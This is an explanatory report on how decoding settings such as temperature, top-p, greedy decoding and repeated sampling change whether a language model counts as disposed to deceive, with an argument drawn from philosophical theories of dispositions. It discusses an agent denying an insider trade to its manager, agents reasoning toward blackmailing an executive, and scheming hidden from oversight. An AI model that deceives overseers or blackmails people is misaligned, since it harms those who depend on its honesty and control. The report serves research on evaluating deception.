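# Greedy decoding, sampling and repeated attempts as definitions of a language model's disposition to deceive

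## How a language model turns probabilities into an answer

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, it estimates what is likely to come next. It assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible replies to a question, and separate software picks one, usually with some randomness. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ, even in whether the reply is honest. For example, an AI agent in a simulated trading job may admit to its manager in one run that it traded on an insider tip, and deny it in the next.

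This makes it hard to say whether a model is disposed to deceive. A model has this disposition if it tends to deceive in certain circumstances, even when it isn't currently deceiving. The same model can look honest under one software setting and deceptive under another.

### Tokens, scores and temperature

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the text back to the network. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

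The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Multiplying many numbers below 1 quickly gives a small result. If every token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 90%, that exact answer would appear about once in 38,000 runs. For most purposes, the total probability of all the texts that share some property, such as all the answers in which the agent denies the trade, is more useful than the probability of one exact text.

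The step from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax, and it has a dial in it, the temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the network's own probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

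Suppose the manager asks the trading agent whether it used the tip, and the next token is either a truthful "Yes", with 90% probability, or a deceptive "No", with 10%. The odds of "No" against "Yes" are 1 to 9. Sampling at temperature *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them and a temperature of 2 takes their square root.

| Temperature | Odds of "No" to "Yes" | Probability of the deceptive answer |
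|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token instead. The network and its scores are the same in every row. A low temperature does not in itself favor honesty. If "No" had started at 60%, a temperature of 0.5 would have raised it to 69%, and a temperature of 0 to 100%.

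### Rules for picking

The decoder is the full rule for turning probabilities into text, including the temperature. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the network produces a whole distribution, and someone must separately decide how to pick from it.

Greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature 0, picks the most probable token at every step. Because it considers only the next token, the text it produces may not be the most probable text overall. Plain sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Its weakness is that it sometimes draws from the long tail of implausible tokens. If these jointly hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's illustration, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer will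 build on it.

Most decoders therefore exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. A drawback is that *k* stays the same whether the next word is obvious or hard to predict. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019).

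These cut-offs are meant to keep out gibberish, but they also remove rare behavior. If the deceptive "No" had a probability of 4% instead of 10%, a top-p of 0.95 would exclude it before the draw, because the honest "Yes" would reach the threshold alone. A tester could then run the prompt a million times and never see the deceptive answer.

Beam search extends several partial texts by one token at each step and keeps the most probable few, so it comes closer than greedy decoding to the most probable whole text. It suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing it produces bland, repetitive text, and according to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems mostly no longer use it.

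Best-of-n selects from finished runs, where a run is one complete answer or one complete sequence of an agent's actions. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) formally defines it as drawing *n* independent answers to a prompt, scoring each with a reward model (a second model that rates answers), and returning the highest-scoring one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. Users will still see more convincing lies if the reward model gives them high scores.

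### An early choice can settle the action

In the "Yes" and "No" example, the outcome depends on a single sampled token. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer or act. The decoder samples the trace's thousands of tokens one at a time, like any other text, and the final action depends on the resulting trace.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that can change the outcome. At each position in one of a model's answers, they swapped in other probable tokens and sampled the rest of the text many times after each swap. Their introductory example is a question about the British head of state. If the text contains "the current year is 2021", the answer is Queen Elizabeth, and with 2024 it is King Charles. In another case, continuations sampled before the 34th token mostly reached the correct answer,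 while nearly all of those sampled after it reached the same wrong one. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were punctuation marks. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now old, but the mechanism applies to token-by-token generation in general.

Similar forks appear when the outcome is an action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models a scenario in which an agent can blackmail an executive, and regenerated the reasoning 100 times from each sentence onward. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as an email threatening to expose the executive's affair, shifted the outcome more than other kinds of sentence did.

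In an invented example, 9% of the trading agent's traces contain a plan to conceal the trade. The probability of "No" is 99% after such a trace and 1% after any other, so the overall rate of denial is again about 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for the final token only cut deception to 1.2% in the one-token example, but here the rate stays at about 9% because the trace has already largely determined the answer. The softmax formula gives the exact effect of temperature on a single token choice, but it can't be applied directly to the outcome of a whole run.

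### Temperature 0 still varies

On ordinary servers, greedy decoding does not give the same text every time, even though it involves no random draw. The standard measurement comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. He got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

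The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. In the post's example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition in the low-level routines depends on the batch size. Batch size changes with server load, and so do the last digits of the scores. The same batch gives the same numbers every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. When the company substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The substitute routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds for a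 job that took 26 by default.

A change in the last digits of the probabilities alters greedy decoding's choice only when the top two words are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If a tiny disturbance reverses their order, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the text continues from that word.

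In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and then in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 changed between the two runs, all where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. In a two-way choice, this corresponds to a split closer than about 51% to 49%. A 90% to 10% split has a gap of 2.2, far outside this range. The width of the range depends on numerical precision. In a further comparison, a coarser 16-bit format produced 320 changes, a finer 16-bit format 45, and the 32-bit format none. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found almost no variation at 32 bits across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size.

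Rare flips add up over a long text, however. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of generated answers to math problems differed somewhere between the single and the batched run without the special training they were testing as a remedy. Other parts of the software can also change the text. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched the library that computes attention, a core operation of these networks, the greedy text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Repeat runs with the same library differed on under 1%. Accuracy changed much less. One model that gave different text on 55% of problems scored 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other.

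None of these experiments measured deception. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern there, with the wording changing often and the verdict rarely, except when a model is almost evenly split between being honest and deceiving. In those cases, the result of a greedy test may depend on the server's load.

### Deception, scheming and plain error

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. In this report, strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone as a means to some end, so false answers given by mistake or at random don't count.

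Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have contrary evidence available but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases, but it is strategic only if the model is pursuing an objective. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason.

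One transcript of a false answer rarely provides all that. Testers can change the incentives and see whether the false answers change too, or look for a plan to deceive in the reasoning trace, but neither method is conclusive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether deception is strategic or a reflex depends on what the deceiver believes, and a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with its context.

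Scheming is covertly pursuing an aim that the developers or users did not intend while appearing to comply. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, where "covert" means concealed from human oversight. An agent that bluffs in a negotiation because its user told it to is deceiving strategically but not scheming. Scheming without deception is harder to imagine, since appearing to comply already creates a false belief, though often by silence. Definitions vary, and so does the number of cases counted as scheming. The annotation guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, requires a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. An agent that hides a botched task just to get it approved would count as scheming under the broader definition but not under *SchemeArena*'s.

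Random choices can produce what looks like deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to doing so. In a quarter of its runs, it makes an insider trade and fails to admit it, but nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect on anybody. Shkolnikov concludes that the ordering of the scores is what counts, so if the truth scores higher but the draw happens to produce a lie, it is an error to treat the lie as the model's preference. The paper calls this error "selection misattribution".

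By that standard, the trading agent that issues denials 10% of the time is honest. But a coin can't model an agent whose behavior depends on whether it has a reason to lie. Suppose the agent issues denials 10% of the time when it has a trade to hide and never when it doesn't. Its denial rate then responds to the incentive, even though it stays far below one half. If the choice comes down to one token, sampling is at temperature 1 and runs are independent, the agent with a trade to hide never lies under greedy decoding, lies in one sampled run out of ten, and has a better than 99% chance of lying at least once in fifty sampled runs. These facts all describe the same model on the same prompt. Which fact about a model's possible outputs makes it deceptive?

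## Deciding what a disposition to deceive is a fact about

Depending on the definition, a disposition to deceive is a fact about the model's most likely output, the probability of deception across all its sampled outputs, or whether deception appears at all in many attempts. Philosophers have argued for decades over a very similar choice, mostly using fragile glasses as their example.

### The definitions in symbols

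Every definition needs a judge, a person or program that reads a run and decides whether it is strategically deceptive. Let *J*(*y*) be 1 if the judge counts run *y* as deceptive and 0 if not. For a model *M* with decoder *D*, the elicitation probability of a prompt *q* is the total probability of all the deceptive runs:

$$p_D(q)=\sum_y P_{M,D}(y\mid q)\,J(y)$$

Under the most-likely-output definition, *M* is disposed to deceive on *q* if its single most probable output is deceptive:

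$$J(y^*)=1,\quad\text{where } y^*=\arg\max_y P_M(y\mid q)$$

In practice, testers use the greedy output as *y\**, although greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. When they test a set of prompts, they can report the share of prompts for which the verdict is "deceptive".

Under the distribution definition, the disposition is a number between 0 and 1, the average elicitation probability over a prompt set *Q*:

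$$R_D(Q)=\sum_{q\in Q} w(q)\,p_D(q)$$

The weights *w*(*q*) add up to 1 and set how much each prompt counts. The deception rate a tester measures is an estimate of this number.

Under the many-attempts definition, *M* is disposed to deceive if at least one of *n* runs is deceptive. If the runs are independent and all use the same prompt, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-p_D(q))^n$$

If a model deceives in 10% of runs on one prompt, its disposition to deceive is 0.1 under the distribution definition, which doesn't settle whether 0.1 is high. Under the many-attempts definition, whether the model counts as deceptive depends on the number of attempts, *n*, and, when *n* is small, on luck.

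| Runs | Chance that the 10% model deceives at least once | Elicitation probability needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

Solving the formula for *p* gives the right-hand column, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. On a single prompt, the many-attempts definition therefore works like a threshold on the elicitation probability, and the tester lowers the threshold by adding runs.

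If the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", the most-likely-output definition also works like a threshold, set at one half, and the 10% model counts as honest. With longer answers, the 10% rate no longer determines how the model is classified. Suppose the agent uses the same sentence whenever it denies the trade, while its admissions come in 100 different wordings with a probability of 0.9% each. The denial is then the most probable output, so the model counts as deceptive even though nine runs in ten are honest.

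An average over several prompts also hides how the lies are spread across them. If ten prompts give a combined rate of 10%, the model may lie in a tenth of its runs on every prompt, or in every run on one prompt and never on the other nine. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such patterns in agents' task success by reporting a floor, the share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share it solves at least once. The same measures can be used for deception. With 50 runs per prompt, the model that always lies on one prompt has a floor and a ceiling of 10%, while the model that lies in a tenth of its runs on every prompt has a floor of 0% and a ceiling close to 100%.

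Researchers who study capabilities also have trouble classifying intermediate probabilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success. It treats success as practically impossible when that probability is below a tiny bound, and the capability as reliable when it is above a much higher one. The paper mostly sets aside the tasks in between, which show high variance. A tester studying deception can't ignore that range, because it includes a model that lies 10% of the time.

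### The simple conditional analysis and chance

The simple conditional analysis is the oldest account of dispositions that philosophers still argue over. It holds that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it would respond that way on receiving the stimulus. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed it. By this account, the trading agent is disposed to deceive if it would deceive when its manager asked about the trade.

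Chance makes it hard to define a disposition by what a thing would do. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek imagines a glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck. The glass is fragile, but it is false that it would break if struck, since it might survive. Some philosophers reply that there is a fact about what would happen, but we can't find it out. Hájek answers by supposing that the glass is struck and survives. The conditional "if struck, it would break" is then plainly false, but the glass was still fragile and survived by luck.

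An agent that denies the trade in 90% of runs, but happens to admit it in the one run a tester reads, got lucky in the same way. The analysis also doesn't distinguish this agent from the one that lies 10% of the time. "It would lie if asked" is false of both, so neither counts as disposed to deceive.

Language models differ from Hájek's glass in that their random draws usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed is fixed and the server computes the scores identically each time, there is a definite fact about what the model would output. "The agent would lie if asked with seed 17" can therefore be true, but a fact about one particular seed is not what people mean by a disposition to deceive.

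Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so "would" has a clear meaning again. The most-likely-output definition, as testers apply it, is the simple conditional analysis with the decoder fixed at temperature 0. It also has the same problem with comparisons as that analysis, one of the five problems that Manley and Wasserman (2008) raise in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false. If the answer is a single word, the definition classifies an agent with a 49% chance of lying and an agent with a 0.01% chance as equally honest, and both as honest.

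### Lewis's glass and its guardian

The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, rejects the simple analysis because of a different counterexample, which he credits to C. B. Martin. A finkish disposition is one that vanishes as soon as anyone tests it. In Lewis's version, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that makes it sturdy the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of the other fragile glasses from its production line, so Lewis counts it as fragile and attributes its survival to the sorcerer.

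Lewis therefore requires a disposition to have a causal basis inside the thing itself. In his reformed analysis, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has some intrinsic property that would, given the stimulus and enough time, join with the stimulus to cause the response. Because the property must be intrinsic, help from the surroundings doesn't count. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother, so the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother.

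For a language model, the natural candidate for an intrinsic property is its weights, the numbers set by training. If two servers run copies of a model with identical weights, one at temperature 0 and the other at temperature 1, the copies are intrinsic duplicates. On Lewis's view they have the same disposition to deceive, however differently they behave. Best-of-n looks more like Willie's case. If a model rarely lies, but a reward model picks the lie whenever one appears because it reads well, the frequent lies in the final output depend on the reward model, just as the danger of messing with Willie depends on his big brother.

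Lewis tells us where to look for the disposition, but not how strong it has to be. Hájek argues that chance defeats the reformed analysis too. A glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck, for example, can keep its whole structure and still survive the blow. Including the random draw in the stimulus could avoid this problem, but it would count every model as disposed to tell every lie that fits in its output. The 10% agent would certainly lie if its manager asked and the draw fell in the tenth of the range that belongs to "No", and the weights would be the intrinsic cause of the lie. Under plain sampling, every text has some draw that produces it, so the same reasoning applies to any model and any such lie, which makes this the many-attempts definition with no limit on the number of attempts.

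### A share of the cases

Philosophers call this kind of repair "getting specific", and Manley and Wasserman have a well-known objection to it. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, retells their example of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block would break if it were dropped on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, but nobody calls it fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass with one unusually strong spot is fragile even though it would survive a blow there.

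Manley and Wasserman conclude that a disposition depends on many conditionals at once. An object is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which the stimulus could occur. The concrete block breaks in one case out of a vast number, and the crystal glass breaks in nearly all of them. This also explains comparisons, since the more fragile of two glasses is the one that would break in more cases. For language models, this is very nearly the distribution definition, and a model that deceives only on one contrived prompt is like the concrete block.

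The translation isn't quite exact, because each case still contains a "would". Vetter gives the example of an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however anyone drops it. It isn't strictly true in any case that the object would break, so the count is zero, even though the object is obviously fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the cases in which it would *probably* break, but concede that this can't measure degrees of fragility. Vetter objects that their fix needs two cut-offs, one for the probability within a case and one for the share of cases, when one would do. She would instead make each case specific enough to settle whether the object breaks, then count the cases in which it does.

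Both proposals have counterparts in testing. Suppose a tester runs each prompt several times and reports the share of prompts on which most runs are deceptive. This counts cases of "would probably", and a model that lies in 10% of runs on every prompt will almost always score zero. On Vetter's proposal, a case is a prompt together with a seed, so the same model scores 10%. The second score seems to me clearly better, because the majority vote discards what the tester wanted to measure.

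The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder problem for proportion accounts. A glass can fall in infinitely many ways, so it is unclear what it means to say that it breaks in a certain share of them. For a language model, "10% of draws" has a precise meaning because the decoder gives the random draws exact probabilities, but nothing does the same for prompts. The tester chooses the weights *w*(*q*), and two testers who choose differently can report different dispositions for the same model without either having made a mistake.

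Vetter has also defended a more permissive view in later work, which the encyclopedia summarizes. On this view, to be fragile is roughly to be able to break, and the definition names no particular stimulus. This is the natural philosophical basis for the many-attempts definition, since a single deceptive run proves that the model can deceive. But Vetter calls something disposed to break only if it breaks in a sufficiently large share of the relevant cases, so the mere possibility of breaking is not enough. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM can produce any text, but very few interesting claims about its abilities are true.

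Specifying the number of runs rules out most of UNIFORM's accidental lies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular ten-token lie about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts. But its first token is "No" about once in 50,000 attempts, so a tester who looked only at that token would have a 95% chance of seeing a "denial" within about 150,000 runs. The judge therefore can't go by the text alone. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioral test that helps. They count an output as aimed at a task if it changes when the relevant part of the prompt changes, but not when only the wording does. For a sampled model, it makes more sense to compare the probabilities of outputs than single outputs. UNIFORM produces "No" equally often whether or not there is a trade to hide, so it fails the test. An agent whose rate of denial rises from 0% to 10% when it has something to hide passes,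 even though most of its runs are honest. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its definition of a capability, which requires the average score to stay well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly.

### Popper's propensities

Besides using proportions of cases, an account of dispositions can allow for chance by treating the chance itself as the disposition, as the philosopher of science Karl Popper did in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959). A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. According to *Propensity Representations of Probability*, one of Popper's main motives was to give an objective meaning to the probability of a single event in quantum mechanics. Single events are a well-known problem for anyone who equates probability with frequency in a long series.

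Testers of language models also need a probability that applies to a single run. They measure a frequency over many runs, but the manager who questions the trading agent gets one answer. Popper's view, which supports the distribution definition more directly than any other account, lets testers say that this one run had a 10% chance of being a lie, even if nobody ever repeats it.

*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* distinguishes two views in Popper's work, that a propensity shows itself in a stable long-run frequency and that it shows itself in the outcome of a single experiment. The paper argues that on either view, nobody can say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probability, so propensities can't explain what probability means. This is a serious problem for a theory of probability, but it does little harm to the distribution definition, which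 doesn't need to explain what probability means because the software computes the probability of every token before it draws one.

### Ten percent of drops and ten percent of conversations

Most people would call a wine glass fragile if it broke in one drop out of ten, and they might well call someone a liar who lied in one conversation out of ten. A rule that requires breaking or lying in more than half of cases would wrongly exclude both. This counts against the most-likely-output definition as an account of what such words ordinarily mean.

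Everyday claims about habits are generally imprecise about numbers. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true, although most mosquitoes don't. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, analyze disposition claims using such sentences, which linguists call generics, and similar sentences about individuals, such as "she smokes". "He lies" seems to be the same kind of sentence, and it can be true of someone who is honest in a great many conversations.

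The two 10% figures measure different things, though. Every drop tests the glass, whereas most conversations give nobody a reason to lie. If only one conversation in five offers a real temptation, someone who lies in 10% of all conversations lies in half of those that tempt them. I suspect this 50% rate is why the word "liar" feels right. Similarly, a model that deceives on 10% of prompts designed to tempt it has a very different disposition from one that deceives on 10% of everyday office tasks, and the second is probably much worse.

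The threshold might also be lower for more serious deceptions. We would call an accountant a fraud for falsifying one set of books out of a hundred, but we would hardly call a friend a liar for inventing an excuse in one conversation out of a hundred. Harding and Sharadin's account of capabilities allows for this. It normally requires reliable success, but they note that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. On this view, the right threshold depends on the act.

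Against this, one can argue that severity affects what we should do about a disposition, not how strong it is. Suppose a laboratory vial breaks in one drop out of a thousand, whether it holds water or nerve gas. People would rightly say that the vial is too fragile for nerve gas, but this is a remark about what they can safely put in it. By the same reasoning, a model that conceals fraud in 0.1% of runs and one that flatters its users in 0.1% of runs have equally strong dispositions, though to do very different things.

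The second argument seems stronger to me, and it is compatible with what people say. On both Manley and Wasserman's account and Vetter's, context determines how large a share is enough for a word like "fragile" to apply, and severity is an obvious part of that context. The share itself is a fact about the object. So the threshold for calling a model deceptive is a practical choice, and the severity of the act can set it. But severity can't change the probability that we compare with the threshold.

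### Whether the decoder belongs to the model

That probability belongs to a model and a decoder together, since the network alone only computes scores. So what has the disposition?

Popper attributed propensities to the whole experimental arrangement. Suárez (2004), in *On Quantum Propensities*, instead defends the view that a quantum system has its propensities independently of the experimental set-up, which affects only how they show. Harding and Sharadin face the same choice for language models. They ask whether the temperature and the sampling procedure are parts of the model or background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase. They ask the same about content filters and the hidden instructions that companies insert before the user's first message.

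Popper's approach treats the decoder as part of the system. The best argument for it is that people only ever use the weights through a decoder. If a company's top-p setting cuts off the deceptive "No", its chatbot never gives that answer, which is what its customers need to know. The decoder can also do more than add noise. In one toy model, a search over whole sequences produces a strategy that greedy decoding never produces. Harding and Sharadin's "fixed-point perspective" supports the same approach in some cases. On this view, it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations.

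The drawback of attributing the disposition to the model and its decoding settings together is that every change of temperature creates a new system. A test at temperature 1 is then, strictly, not a test of the product that runs at 0.7. Anyone can download open weights and run them with any decoder, so whether such a model is disposed to deceive has no answer until someone picks a setting. A developer could also remove the disposition by editing one line of a configuration file, and a user could restore it just as easily, but it would be odd to say that the model's character had changed twice.

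Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and they treat the decoder, like the prompt, as part of the circumstances that the tester must specify. This fits the way researchers work, since they routinely run one model at several temperatures and report the results as facts about that model. Hájek treats matches in a similar way. A match in a kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not, so he recommends including the environment in the description of the stimulus. For a language model, "disposed to lie when asked about the trade" would become "disposed to lie when asked about the trade at temperature 1 with no cut-off".

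The drawback is that any disposition to deceive has to be stated with a list of conditions, and those conditions may explain most of the behavior. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of models' values, tested five models under each of five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. The experiment varied prompts rather than decoders and measured values rather than deception, but the 21% suggests that models have some tendencies that persist across circumstances. Researchers can isolate those tendencies only if they distinguish the model from its circumstances.

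Harding and Sharadin count a model as able to do something if there are *some* background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt. Their procedure therefore excludes runs in which the model isn't trying. To fit a disposition to deceive, their account would have to include those runs, because the disposition depends on how often the model tries. An agent that lies to its manager in 10% of runs, and lies convincingly each time, is fully capable of deception but doesn't lie in the other 90%.

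The decoder might also interfere with a disposition that the weights already have. Philosophers call such interference masking. A fragile glass inside thick packing material stays fragile, although it won't break when struck. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, notes that Lewis's analysis solves the problem of finks but not that of masks, and Lewis himself thought that talk of masking might be only a different style of book-keeping. The idea has strong intuitive appeal for language models, because a top-p of 0.95 that removes a 4% "No" looks like packing material.

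A decoding setting can count as interference only relative to some undisturbed behavior. The obvious candidate for that behavior is sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off, which uses the network's probabilities unchanged. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that developers typically apply temperature when they use a model, not when they train it. Very high temperatures look like interference on any view. In *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy, three models changed little between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, but at high temperatures two of them failed to follow the answer format, while the third held up better. A model that can no longer follow the format isn't revealing a hidden character.

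The network also does not receive the temperature as an input. When *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own sampling temperature, Gemini mostly failed to recognize that it had one, and some of its answers confused the setting with body temperature. This fits the view that the decoder acts on the network from outside, but it is weak evidence about where the boundary of a model lies, since a person can be equally ignorant of their own blood pressure.

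But the interference story works equally well in reverse. A defender of greedy decoding can say that the weights favor the truth, and that random draws obscure this by occasionally producing a lie. This is how Shkolnikov's "selection misattribution" treats a low-scoring lie. The draw is then a mimicker, like the Hater of Styrofoam in Lewis's paper, who tears up styrofoam dishes whenever he hears someone strike one. The dishes break, but not because they are fragile. Lewis explains that fragile things break by a certain direct and standard process, and the dishes don't. For a model that normally runs at temperature 1, however, drawing from the scores is the standard process. It produces the honest answers as well as the lies, so it is hard to see why only the lies should count as mimicry.

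Temperature 1 isn't a perfectly neutral baseline either. In reinforcement learning, developers sample runs from the model and reward the good ones, so the decoder they use helps shape the weights. If they sample at another temperature, that temperature is about as natural a baseline as 1. It helps to describe a decoder as interfering with the model's disposition in extreme cases, such as when a cut-off removes a behavior entirely or a temperature produces gibberish. But we can't use interference to choose between ordinary settings without already assuming which one is natural.

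Harding and Sharadin's choice therefore seems the most workable for a claim about a model. They attribute the disposition to the weights and treat the decoder as one of the circumstances that the claim must state. For a claim about a product whose decoder never changes, their fixed-point rule makes the decoder part of the system being tested. Temperature 0 has no special status by default in either case, so anyone who judges a model by its most likely output needs a reason for choosing that setting over the one at which people use the model.

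## Judging a model by its most likely output

Most of the reasons for judging a model at temperature 0 are practical. A greedy test needs only one run per prompt, two testers with the same setup should reach the same verdict, and an unlucky sample can't make an honest model look deceptive. But testers can get some of these advantages without greedy decoding.

### The case for a single greedy run

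Greedy decoding can require far fewer answers than sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to harmful requests by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or more than three million answers per model. The greedy part of the same experiment took 313 answers per model. For agents, whose runs can last hours, even ten runs per prompt may take more time or money than a tester has.

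Repeatability matters because sampled scores can vary widely between runs. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models seven standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with plain sampling at temperature 1. On a set of 164 programming problems, the best of 128 sampled runs by Qwen2-7B, a small open model, scored 27 points higher than the worst, so a tester who ran the test once could have got either score.

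Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but not the part caused by rounding on the server. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying on the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic decoding as a general default, but they still want exact repeatability for some jobs, such as checking that a software update has broken nothing or replaying a past incident.

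The argument about unlucky draws includes the further claim that greedy decoding gives a truer picture of the model. Song and colleagues' results offer some support for this. In their main comparison, which covers seven models on six of the tests, the greedy score beat the average sampled score in 32 of the 42 cases. The gap was largest in programming, where Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average with sampling. The exception was AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, on which sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models. All the models are now old, but if random draws mostly add mistakes, a defender of greedy decoding can say that an occasional sampled lie is probably a mistake too.

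One of the paper's own examples weakens this argument. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the problem asks how many he can miss before the ones he attends cost more than $10 each, in which case his parents won't sign him up again. The answer is four, because $60 covers six classes at $10 each. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was four, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding. But the greedy answer reached the right number by faulty reasoning. It divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 a class, then subtracted the 6 from 10. Here greedy decoding kept an accident that happened to give the right answer, and it would repeat that accident in every run.

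A higher score is also the wrong thing to look for when testing whether a model deceives. It may be reasonable to judge a model's programming ability by its best work, but a test for deception needs to show what the model typically does, and the greedy answer to the karate problem was highly atypical.

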